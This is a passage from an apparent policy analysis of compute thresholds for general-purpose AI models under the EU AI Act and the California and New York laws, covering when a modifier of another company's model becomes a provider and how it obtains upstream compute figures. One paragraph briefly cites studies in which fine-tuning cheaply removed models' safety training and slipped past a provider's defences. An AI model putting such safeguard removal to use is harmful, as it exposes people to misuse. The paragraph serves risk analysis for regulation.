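The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed. Each listed company accepts that it is over both the compute and the revenue thresholds. A missing name is much harder to interpret, because the company may have trained a smaller model, earned too little, stayed out of New York or ignored the law.

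#### Federal practice and South Korea

The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 came closer to the European approach. No general federal duty to report training compute appears to have replaced it since President Trump revoked the order.

South Korea requires covered developers to report to the Ministry of Science and ICT, but it is unclear whether the report must state a compute figure. The rules also set conditions other than compute, so if a developer does not report, the ministry cannot infer that the developer's compute was below the threshold.

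### Developers just below the line

Under the European rules, the Commission automatically receives a figure only from providers that place themselves above the threshold. The 30% tolerance shows where this leaves it:

| Provider's own estimate | Range of true totals | What the provider must send unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 to 6.5 × 10^24 | No compute figure |
| 9 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 | No compute figure |
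| 1.1 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 | Estimate and method |
| 3 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 to 3.9 × 10^25 | Estimate and method |

The providers at 9 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 are almost equally likely to have misjudged which side of the threshold they are on, but only the second reports its estimate to an official. A choice between two defensible estimates can therefore decide whether the Commission learns of a model's compute. The provider at 3 × 10^25 has to explain its method even though no plausible error would put it below the threshold.

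The AI Office can request the lower provider's documentation, but it first needs a reason to suspect that company. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office's first formal requests, in August 2026, concerned safety and security, and transparency and copyright. The Commission encourages informal contact during training, but a provider that believes it is just under the threshold has little to gain from drawing attention to itself.

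A lower threshold that applied only to filing would close much of this gap. If providers had to send their estimate and method from 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP upwards, without taking on any other duty, the Commission would hear from every provider whose true total could exceed 10^25 FLOP within the permitted error. Filing would take little extra work, since these companies have to make the estimate anyway. The lower threshold would still miss a provider whose estimate was much too low because it left out a whole category of computation, such as generating the teacher's text.

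The European Commission says the 10^25 FLOP threshold is under review, and Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 so that the regulator can concentrate on fewer models. If the Commission raised it without setting a separate filing threshold, a provider that estimated 9 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer have to report its figure.

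## Working out whether a modified model is covered

A company that trains someone else's model further has to know whether it has become the provider of a new model before it can tell what it must declare. The AI Act acknowledges that companies can turn existing models "into new models" but sets no conditions for when this happens. The European Commission fills the gap in its guidelines with the one-third rule, which a downstream modifier can apply in five steps:

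1. Check that it, and not the original provider, is the one making the modification.
2. Find out or estimate the original model's training compute, and establish whether the original is a systemic-risk model.
3. Compare the compute used for the modification with a third of the original's. If the modification used more, the modifier becomes the provider of the modified model.
4. If it can neither know nor estimate the original's compute, use a fixed line instead: 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (a third of 10^25) for a systemic-risk original, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (a third of 10^23) for any other.
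5. If it has become a provider, work out whether the modified model also carries systemic risk.

### Who is making the modification

The first step, identifying who modified the model, is easy when a company downloads a model's weights and trains them on its own chips. It is harder when a company fine-tunes a closed model through an API. The customer supplies the training examples and pays, while the model's owner runs the training in its own data centre and keeps the resulting weights. The European Commission would decide such cases individually, and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. On that basis, the owner would usually be the modifier, and the customer would not need to know how much compute was used to train the original model.

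The Commission treats everything a provider later does to its model as part of the same model, but it is unclear whether fine-tuning by customers also counts towards the original provider's compute total. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that by late 2023 more than 18,000 organisations were using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows customers to modify models. If 18,000 customers had each fine-tuned a model with 10^21 FLOP, the total would be 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding these amounts together would make little sense, since each customer's version includes no other customer's fine-tuning, but the guidelines do not rule it out.

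A modifier cannot avoid the rule by hiring a contractor to run the training, because the European Commission regards a company that has a model developed on its behalf and places it on the market as the provider. If the original provider commissioned the work, the compute counts towards the original model's total. A company that keeps its modified model in-house may also be covered, because using a model for internal processes counts as placing it on the market if those processes are essential to a service the company sells or affect people's rights in the EU. A bank that fine-tunes a model to assess loan applications could therefore be a provider without selling the model.

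The modifier should also read the original model's licence before calculating compute. If the upstream developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product there becomes the model's provider, however little it changed the model.

### Comparing the modification with the original

If the original model does not have systemic risk, the modifier appears to need only the narrower of the European Commission's two compute counts, which covers computation that directly updates parameters. If the original does have systemic risk, the modifier needs the cumulative count. For example, a modifier might use 2 × 10^24 FLOP for training and 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private training text. It would compare 2 × 10^24 FLOP with a third of the original model's compute if that model does not have systemic risk, and 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP if it does.

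The comparison is often simpler than it looks. If the modifier trains every parameter of a dense model and leaves its size unchanged, the number of parameters cancels out:

(6 × parameters × new tokens) ÷ (6 × parameters × original tokens) = new tokens ÷ original tokens

A modifier exceeds the threshold when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For Apertus, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the limit would be 5 trillion. A modifier that freezes nearly all the parameters performs about 4 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, so it could train on up to half as many tokens as the original developer, or 7.5 trillion, before exceeding the threshold.

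This cancellation is also why the European Commission made the threshold relative. Training on a trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 7 billion parameters and 4.2 × 10^23 for one with 70 billion. If two companies modified these models this way, a fixed threshold of 10^23 would cover only the one with the larger model. Under the relative rule, both companies are equally far from the threshold if their original models were trained on equal amounts of text.

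The rationale for setting a threshold comes from EU product law, under which a product overhauled to change its performance or purpose may count as a new product. The Commission expects a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute to change the model significantly, in ways that matter to authorities and to companies building on it. A modification that large will also have used a lot of data, which makes the duties on copyright and training content relevant. If the original model carried systemic risk, its provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a modification would alter that risk.

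These are reasons for a high threshold, but the guidelines contain no data showing that models change significantly at a third rather than at a tenth or a half. The Commission calls the figure indicative. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so a modifier who stays below a third is probably, but not certainly, outside the rules.

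### What follows for a new provider

According to the European Commission, when a modifier becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model, its technical documentation need only cover the modification, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content need only cover the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. The exemptions for open-source models depend on how the modifier releases its own version, so a company that turns an open model into a closed product would not qualify.

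If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too. The modifier then has all the duties of a systemic-risk provider, starting with notifying the Commission. The duties to assess and reduce risk are hard to limit to the modification, because a test for dangerous abilities has to run on the whole model.

A developer that misjudges whether its modified model is covered now risks more than a fine. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them.

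### Case 1: the upstream developer stays silent

Suppose training the original model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A modifier that knows this figure has a threshold of 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. If the modifier can neither know nor estimate the figure, its threshold is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 50 times lower. On H100 chips at 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, reaching the higher threshold would cost about $230 million and reaching the lower one about $4.7 million.

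A company that fine-tunes this model with 10^25 FLOP has added 2% to the original's compute. If the upstream developer has published its figure, the company has no provider duties. If the developer has kept the figure secret, the company may have all the duties of a systemic-risk provider. The upstream developer loses nothing by its silence, and may even discourage a competitor. (Whether the modifier has a right to the figure is a matter for the next section.)

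The modifier can avoid the fallback by estimating the original model's compute, and a rough estimate may be enough. If an outside estimate accurate to within a factor of three put the original at 5 × 10^26, the true figure would be at least 1.7 × 10^26, and the modification is far below a third of that (5.6 × 10^25). However, the European Commission refers modifiers to its general estimation rules, which allow an error of only 30%. On a strict reading, a modifier with a rougher estimate "cannot estimate" the value and has to use the fallback. Ignoring an estimate that settles the question would be perverse, but the guidelines do not explicitly accept rougher estimates, so the modifier should keep a record of how it reached its lower bound.

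The fallback can be even harsher for ordinary models. If the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the threshold is 3 × 10^24 FLOP when the modifier knows this and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 90 times lower, when it does not. On the same assumptions, reaching the lower threshold costs about $47,000, which a small start-up could afford.

Under the two fallback thresholds, a company that uses 10^24 FLOP to modify a model of unknown training compute takes on a provider's duties if the original is an ordinary model, but not if it is a systemic-risk model. This is odd, because the systemic-risk model is the more dangerous one.

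### Case 2: the total passes 10^25 but the modification is small

Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and carries no systemic risk, and another company uses another 2 × 10^24 to modify it. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the systemic-risk threshold. But the modification used only 22% as much compute as the original training, so under the one-third rule the modifier is not a provider.

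The AI Act requires the provider to notify the European Commission. The original provider's model is still at 9 × 10^24, because the Commission adds later work to that total only if the provider did it or had it done, and explicitly excludes modifications by other companies. The original provider may not know that the modification exists. On a plain reading of the guidelines, then, nobody has to notify the Commission of a model that the Act presumes to have systemic risk.

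The Commission could try to close this gap by relying on the word "indicative" and arguing that crossing 10^25 is a significant change in systemic risk, whatever the size of the modification. The modifier would then be the provider and would have to notify the Commission. The modifier could reply that the Commission published a numerical test so that companies would not have to guess, and that adding 22% to a model's compute rarely transforms it. This reply seems stronger for a routine fine-tune than for one that has made the model much more capable.

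However, if the original provider commissioned the modification, the 2 × 10^24 FLOP counts towards that provider's total, and the provider must notify.

Measurement error makes this case less clear. If each company's estimate could be wrong by 30%, the original model took between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the modification took between 1.4 × 10^24 and 2.6 × 10^24. The modification could therefore have used from 12% to 41% of the original's compute. A modifier in this position has good reason to consult the AI Office informally.

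### Case 3: the upstream figure decides the class

If the modifier adds 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to the same original, the modification uses 39% of the original's compute and the modifier becomes a provider. The presumption for modified systemic-risk models does not apply, because the original was not a systemic-risk model. But the modifier must still classify its own model. The compute inherited from the original brings that model's total to 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, so the modifier must notify.

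The result depends heavily on the original's compute:

| Original model | Modification as a share of the original | Total | Modifier's position after adding 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | 70% | 8.5 × 10^24 | Provider, ordinary duties |
| 9 × 10^24 | 39% | 1.25 × 10^25 | Provider, presumed systemic risk |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 29% | 1.55 × 10^25 | Not a provider |
| Unknown, no systemic risk | Unknown | Unknown | Provider; class uncertain |
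| Unknown, systemic risk | Unknown | Above 10^25 if the original is | Provider, presumed systemic risk |

The modifier has the heaviest duties when the original took between 6.5 × 10^24 and 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. Below that range, the total compute stays under the threshold. Above it, the modification uses less than a third of the original's compute, so a company that modifies a larger and probably more capable model has no provider duties. This happens because the rules combine a relative threshold with an absolute one. It is defensible only if the provider of the larger model, which already has systemic-risk duties, takes likely modifications into account.

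In the fourth row, the modifier knows that it is a provider but cannot calculate the total that determines whether it must notify. It can describe its approximations in a notification, but it first needs some reason to think that one is due.

### How many modifications come near a third

In July 2025 the European Commission expected few modifications to meet the criterion, which it described as primarily forward-looking. On its question-and-answer page, it goes further, saying that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". It gives no count in either place. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study of methods for improving finished models, in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

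Published training figures point the same way, at least for ordinary fine-tuning:

- The preference-training stage of Tülu 405B took one eighty-thousandth of the original model's compute.
- The further training behind the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 used about 13% as many tokens as the original run.
- If a separate company had done DeepSeek-R1's post-training, its modification would have been about 25% of the original.

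The developers of Apertus and DeepSeek-R1 were extending their own models, so the one-third rule would not have applied to them. But their work shows that lengthy further training or reinforcement learning can bring a modification close to that threshold. A modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute when it accounts for more than a quarter of the combined total.

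The fallback could affect many more companies than the one-third threshold. Thomson Reuters spent less than $450,000 on its final training run. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, $450,000 buys 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly ten times the fallback for an ordinary original model. The number of modifiers with provider duties may therefore depend more on how many original models have training compute that outsiders cannot estimate than on how much training the modifiers do.

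### Whether California counts inherited compute

California has no one-third rule. SB 53 also lacks the separate fine-tuning threshold in the vetoed SB 1047, and two of SB 53's definitions support different conclusions about whether a modified model is covered.

AGORA's copy of the act defines a frontier model by an operation count that includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A frontier developer is someone who has trained a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computing power. Suppose one company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and another fine-tunes it with 10^24. The second company's status as a frontier developer depends on whether the first company's operations count toward its total.

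**The fine-tuner does not inherit the original model's compute.** On this reading, the sentence on preceding models specifies which stages a company must add up, and the words "the person has used" limit the total to the company's own work. The fine-tuner used 10^24 operations, so it is far below the threshold. The blog post *More on SB 53*, written shortly before the bill passed, takes this view. It concludes that a company with revenue above $500 million could avoid the act's heavier duties by licensing someone else's model and customising it.

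**The original run's compute counts toward the fine-tuner's total.** A reader commenting on the same post asks why the original run would not count when the definition expressly includes it. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the counting rule. That rule refers to "a preceding foundation model" without requiring that the developer made it. On this reading, the company doing the fine-tuning has used more than 2 × 10^26 operations for legal purposes, and anyone who fine-tunes a frontier model, however slightly, may become a frontier developer.

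Neither law firms nor officials have clearly resolved whether a developer that modifies another developer's model must count the compute used to train the original. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) counts the original run together with later modifications, without specifying who made them. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* likewise describes the compute as cumulative. Both descriptions could apply equally to a developer that updates its own model and to one that inherits a model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis from the week the bill passed, repeats the "person has used" wording in its summary of the definitions but omits the sentence on preceding models.

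The first reading seems better, because the words "the person has used" would add almost nothing to the definition if inherited compute counted as the fine-tuner's own. The sentence on preceding models has a purpose even if inherited compute doesn't count. It stops a developer from training a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, adding 2 × 10^25 later and treating the two as separate. The legislature also said in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, which is hard to reconcile with covering every fine-tuner.

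But the first reading leaves a gap like the one in Case 2. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 3 × 10^25, the total exceeds 10^26, but neither company has used that many itself. New York's amended act closely follows California's definitions, so the same question is likely to arise there. California's Department of Technology could propose clearer wording in its yearly review.

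*More on SB 53* also warns that a frontier model's original developer might have to report on changes made by strangers, because the act requires a transparency report for "a substantially modified version" of a frontier model. The post proposed a sentence to exclude this, but the enacted text does not include it. Still, the duty arises when a frontier developer deploys the modified version, so an original developer that has nothing to do with releasing it should not have to report on it.

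### The case for and against regulating modifiers

The main weakness of the one-third rule is that a modifier can make a model more dangerous with very little computation. Williams and colleagues describe studies in which researchers cheaply removed models' safety training while largely preserving their abilities. In one, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 through its API to act on harmful instructions, and the owner's defences did not detect it. In another, training on harmless, widely used data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. Small modifications can also add capability. In the 2023 study mentioned earlier, most techniques improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many improved them more than a twentyfold increase would have.

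Duties on the original developer alone may not deal with modified models. Williams and colleagues point out that the developer cannot predict every modification and can do little about them after releasing the weights. A company could also set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent from doing. Direct duties on modifiers would let a regulator intervene, and even a simple registration duty would let it see who is modifying which models.

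The strongest objection to covering modified models is the burden on small developers. The model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Their makers range from individuals to multinational companies. Rules that a large company can comply with could drive a start-up out of the market or lead it to ignore the law, and a regulator would struggle to supervise so many developers. Few people have the expertise to assess the safety of an advanced model, so requiring thousands of assessments could lower their quality. A modifier may also be unable to assess a model properly if it has only API access or does not know how the original developer trained it.

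The evidence of harm is also thin. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases surprisingly scarce, perhaps because it is difficult to trace an incident to a particular modification. They therefore recommend starting with voluntary guidance for modifiers and binding duties on upstream developers to take likely modifications into account. If harms from modified models continue, they would add duties for a small group of modifiers. A modifier would be in this group if the law already covered the original model and one of two conditions held:

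- the modifier had knowingly or intentionally altered the safeguards in a significant way
- it had other reasons to believe the modification could create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the upstream developer, much better results on high-risk tasks or a large amount of compute

These modifiers would register and show either that they had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that they had taken measures against it. For the compute condition, Williams and colleagues suggest a line that might start at 10% of the threshold for regulating the original, or 10^24 FLOP with the European systemic-risk threshold. This is about 170 times lower than the one-third line for the original in Case 1, but crossing it would be only one sign of risk and would not by itself make the modifier a provider.

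This proposal targets dangerous changes better than the one-third rule does, but it is harder to check. An official can compare two compute figures, but would need evidence of what the modifier knew to show that it had deliberately weakened a safeguard. A careless modifier that never tested its model might meet neither condition. The Commission's rule is cruder, but its high threshold exempts almost all small developers as long as they can find out the original model's compute. The fallback for when they can't puts them at a disadvantage.

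### Testing for changed behaviour

A regulator could also measure how much the modified model's behaviour differs from the original's. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), one of the external studies for the Joint Research Centre, proposes two ways to do this.

**Capability profiles.** Testers score the original and modified models in four broad areas of ability and add up the differences. If the original scores 5, 4, 4 and 3 and the modified model scores 5, 5, 4 and 5, the distance is 0 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. The modified model would count as new if the distance exceeded a set threshold. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer a sum to the largest single difference because the distances of successive changes in the same direction add up, so a company could not stay below the threshold by improving a model in many small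 steps. The Commission's guidelines, by contrast, do not specify whether a modifier that trains twice, each time with 20% of the original's compute, has to add the two together.

**Answer-by-answer similarity.** Testers give both models the same multiple-choice questions and compare the probabilities that each assigns to every option. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

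similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

With an observed agreement of 0.85 and an expected agreement of 0.70, the similarity is 0.15 ÷ 0.30 = 0.5. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than between two unrelated models. This method can detect changes in a narrow field such as chemistry only if the testers choose questions from that field.

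Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by their wide range of abilities. But a profile could miss the modifications that worry Williams and colleagues, since a model that has lost its safeguards may have the same abilities as before and just be more likely to use them for harm. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise this and suggest adding a profile of the model's tendencies, but leave that to future work.

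Pacchiardi and colleagues also set no numerical threshold for either measurement, because they regard that as a policy choice that needs data on real modifications. A modifier can calculate compute in advance, but it can run the tests only once it has a modified model. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour. They suggest experiments to find out which quantities, such as compute or the amount of data, best predict the change. These experiments would also show whether the Commission's threshold of a third is sensible.

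Behavioural tests have a great advantage for officials because they require access to the two models but no training records. They could therefore be most useful where the fallback now applies. A modifier that cannot learn the original model's compute could show that its version behaves much like the original, instead of becoming a provider because another company withheld the compute figure.

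## Getting figures from upstream developers

A company that modifies someone else's model needs to know how much compute went into the original. If it can't find out or estimate the figure, the low fallback thresholds apply. The AI Act requires most upstream developers to record their training compute, but it does not require them to share the figure with companies that build on their models.

### What the AI Act makes upstream developers share

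Annex XI of the Act lists what a provider must document for the authorities, including training compute. The European Commission's *Annex XII*, which is much shorter, lists what the provider must give downstream companies. The only item that helps with a compute estimate is point 1(f), "the architecture and number of parameters". Point 2(c) covers the training data, but only its type, provenance and curation. The annex does not mention operations, the number of tokens, training time or energy. A company that receives everything on the list therefore has only one of the two main inputs to the architecture method, the number of parameters.

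Some companies that build on a model cannot demand even this. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, model providers owe this information to "providers of AI systems who intend to integrate" the model. A company that fine-tunes a model and sells a chatbot based on it qualifies, but one that offers only the new weights may not. A company that uses a closed teacher model just to generate training text has the hardest counting problem, but it almost certainly does not qualify because it never builds the teacher into a system.

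#### The documentation form

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which providers can sign to help demonstrate compliance, turns the two annexes into a single form. For each item, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks whether the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies receive it:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
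|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Training tokens | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Training time | Days elapsed and chip-days | One of four ranges | Nothing |
| Energy used for training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |
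| Computation for a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |
| Categories of data source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Names of the models it was built from | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Providers must give downstream companies the items meant for them without waiting for a request. The AI Office must request the items meant for it, and may ask only for what it strictly needs at the time.

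Annex XII seems to require the number of parameters, but the form's parameter row gives downstream companies only a range, such as 100 billion to 500 billion. Signing the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as the European Commission acknowledges in its objectives, so a downstream company has a good argument for demanding the exact number.

The company in the running example cannot tell how many active parameters its teacher has, and the sample-task row would have helped. An official can use that row to calculate the number, but a customer cannot. If generating 100,000 tokens takes 4 × 10^16 FLOP, each token takes 4 × 10^11 FLOP. At 2 operations per parameter, the model has about 200 billion active parameters.

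The parameter range would still be of some use to that company. Its total reaches 10^25 only if the teacher has at least 100 billion active parameters. If the teacher's owner disclosed a range of 50 billion to 100 billion, or a lower one, generating the 10 trillion tokens could bring the total up to the threshold but not past it. The compute for reading the instructions and grading the answers would still have to be added. A range of 100 billion to 500 billion would not show whether the total reaches the threshold, because the form counts all parameters and the active ones could number fewer than 100 billion.

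#### Asking for more

Signatories must publish contact details for requests and give downstream companies further information if they need it, normally within 14 days. According to the European Commission, this commitment is meant to help those companies understand the model's capabilities and limitations well enough to integrate it, and to help them comply with the Act.

A modifier could argue that it needs the compute figure for the second purpose because it cannot apply the one-third rule without it. The upstream developer could reply that the text joins the purposes with "and", so the information has to serve both, and a compute total does little to help anyone integrate a model. It could also point out that the commitment leaves trade secrets protected. The modifier's argument seems reasonable for a range or a minimum figure, which would answer its question while disclosing little, but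 weaker for the exact total. Either way, asking takes little effort, and a written refusal is evidence that the modifier tried to find out.

### What a modifier can estimate

The missing token count is partly available from the summary of training content that every provider of a general-purpose model must publish. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires providers to report the size of their data for each modality, such as text or images, in one of three "very broad ranges". For text, the ranges are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, according to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data portal.

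A modifier can multiply the two ranges together, and then by 6, to get a range for the original model's compute. Only the lower end matters for the one-third rule, because a modification that uses less than a third of the lowest possible compute also uses less than a third of the true amount.

| What the modifier knows about a dense model | Original compute | Modification that stays below a third |
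|---|---|---|
| 100–500 billion parameters, 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^20 to 3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^20 |
| 100–500 billion parameters, more than 10 trillion tokens | At least 6 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |
| 70 billion parameters, more than 10 trillion tokens | At least 4.2 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| 70 billion parameters, 17 trillion tokens | 7.1 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^24 |

The middle range for text is nearly useless because its upper end is 10,000 times its lower end. The top range gives a minimum that many modifiers could rely on. The modifier in the second row could use 60 times as much compute as the fallback for ordinary models allows. Maynard, who maintains a data set of these summaries, compared 11 of them and found six models in the top range and five in the middle one. Maynard places Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark in the top range and Microsoft's Phi-4 models in the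 middle one.

The last row uses the figures for Apertus 1.5. In its summary, the Swiss AI Initiative (2026) ticked the top range and also wrote in 17 trillion tokens, which the template allows but does not require. The top range gives only a minimum, so the added number makes an estimate possible.

These minimums can be too high for mixture-of-experts models if the modifier knows only the total number of parameters. For Trinity Large, the ranges would give at least 6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the estimate from its active parameters is 1.3 × 10^24. A modifier that relied on the ranges could use 2 × 10^24 FLOP and believe it was below a third of the original model's compute, when it had actually used more than the original did.

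A summary may also describe more than one model. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, criticises Google for covering a whole family of models in one summary despite large differences in how it trained them. The smaller models in such a family may have been trained on far less text than the range suggests.

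### Open models

Most companies that modify a model on their own chips start from published weights, and the providers of those models often have no duty to give them documentation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the open-source exemption covers documentation for both downstream companies and authorities. A provider that monetises the model does not qualify for the exemption.

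A modifier loses little by not having Annex XII in this case. It can count the parameters in the weights and usually work out from the architecture how many are active. These figures are better than the range a closed provider would give. The public summary is still compulsory, so the modifier also has a range for the number of tokens. However, it has no right to ask for anything more, and the AI Office may have no file to consult on its behalf.

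### The missing list of systemic-risk models

Before choosing a fallback threshold, a modifier has to know whether the original model is a systemic-risk model. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 52* should make this easy to check, because it requires the Commission to ensure that a list of these models is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. However, no such list appears to have been public by early December 2026, 16 months after providers' notification duties began.

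A list of model names would settle which fallback applies, but it would be an unreliable guide to compute, because it could include designated models that used less than 10^25 FLOP and omit models above the threshold whose providers had won an exception. If each entry recorded whether the model was listed because of its compute, a modifier would know that a model listed for that reason had used at least 10^25 FLOP, and could use up to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP knowing that this was below a third. The fallback for systemic-risk models is the same figure, so the modifier would gain only certainty about which fallback applies.

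### Other ways to get a figure

A modifier that cannot get enough from the documentation has five other possible routes. The last two would need new arrangements.

| Route | What the modifier learns | Who bears the cost | Who answers for a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card or technical report | Sometimes the total, more often some of the inputs | Upstream developer | Usually nobody but the modifier |
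| Outside estimate | A total that may be wrong by a factor of three | Whoever makes the estimate | Nobody but the modifier |
| Contract | Whatever the parties agree | Both parties | Upstream developer, up to any limit in the contract |
| Yes-or-no answer from the regulator | Whether its modification exceeds a third | The public | Upstream developer, if it misinformed the regulator |
| Bill of materials | The compute of each component | Every developer in the chain | Whoever entered the figure, unless the licence excludes liability |

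The last column matters because a provider's duties depend on how much computation the original model actually used. A modifier that relied on a wrong figure may have been a provider all along. Its good faith should count in its favour if the Commission considers a fine, but it would still have to produce the documentation.

#### Published figures and outside estimates

No European rule requires a developer to publish its training compute, and the template for the public summary has no field for it. This makes it hard to tell how many leading developers still publish a total. The closest regular count covers the public summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out a way to grade them, which the lab now applies in a public tracker.

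By 7 August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and thought another 20 were missing. By early December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. More developers are publishing, but the number of missing summaries has grown about as fast. In August, the Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries nor taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq.

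The best grades go mostly to small or open projects. Apertus has an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 has a C and a D+. These grades measure disclosure about data, so they are only indirect evidence about compute, but small or open projects seem likely to disclose more about compute too. Apertus and EngGPT2, whose developers published enough to estimate compute by both methods, are below the systemic-risk threshold.

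For most closed models, modifiers have only outside estimates, such as those in Epoch AI's database. To allow for a threefold error, a careful modifier would divide the estimate by three to get a minimum, then by three again to apply the rule. It could therefore use only a ninth as much compute as the published figure, or 10^25 FLOP for a model estimated at 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Outside estimates also get rougher as developers disclose less.

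#### Contract clauses

A paying customer can ask the upstream developer to guarantee a figure, which doesn't have to be the exact total. A modifier that plans to use 10^24 FLOP only needs to know that the original model took at least 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a competitor would learn very little about a frontier model from a guarantee of that minimum.

The clause would have to specify which of the Commission's two counts it uses, since the total that includes private synthetic data can be much higher. It should also identify the version of the model, because a later update changes the total, and say what happens if the figure is wrong. The Commission could still treat the modifier as a provider whatever the contract says, but the contract can make the upstream developer pay for the resulting documentation, testing and delay.

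Large customers can negotiate such terms, but a start-up that accepts a standard API agreement usually cannot. Open-model licences commonly exclude all warranties. Contracts are therefore least likely to help the small modifiers that the fallback affects most.

#### A yes-or-no answer from the regulator

The AI Office is in a better position than any customer because it either has the upstream developer's figure or can ask for it. A modifier could tell the Office how much compute it planned to use. To keep the upstream developer's figure confidential, the Office could say only whether the planned amount was above or below a third of the compute used to train the original model.

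Repeated questions would undermine this. If outsiders know only that a model took between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, each answer can halve the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, so six well-chosen questions would narrow the total to within about 11%. The Office would have to limit each company to one question per real project and watch for groups of companies that pooled their answers.

The Commission does not appear to offer this service. Its page on submitting documents lists notifications, requests for reassessment, incident reports and safety frameworks, but not queries from modifiers. The Office would also have to show that it needed the upstream figure for its own work. It should be able to, because identifying providers is part of enforcing the Act. For models covered by the open-source exemption, the Office might have to ask the developer to produce an estimate that no rule had required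 the developer to keep.

Of the five routes, this one provides the most reliable figure with the least disclosure. Mondaq notes that a provider risks a fine if it gives the Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. A careless number in a technical report may have no consequences. Signatories of the Code must also keep old versions of their documentation for 10 years after release, so the figure should still exist when someone modifies an older model.

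#### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable file that lists a program's components. A similar file could accompany an AI model and list its base model, teacher models and data sets. It could also record the compute used at each stage and the counting rule the developer applied, so that software could add up the compute.

Upstream figures would help most when several companies modify a model in turn. A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own modification, so the European documentation for the newest version may cover only the latest step. Suppose company A trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, B adds 2.5 × 10^24 and C adds 3 × 10^24. B added more than a third of A's compute, so B is a provider. C added 35% of the 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP already used, so C is also a provider, and the total for its model is 1.15 × 10^25. If C saw only B's documentation,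 it could mistake 2.5 × 10^24 for the whole of the earlier compute and calculate a total of 5.5 × 10^24, about half the true figure.

Unique identifiers for each component would also prevent double counting when a developer merges two models with a shared base. However, a single missing entry would make every later total too low, and a developer could change the numbers in an ordinary file. Signing the files would make such changes detectable. The form's row for the names of earlier models is a start, but it has no compute figures. Adding them would require the same disclosure that upstream developers now avoid.

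### The complaint channel

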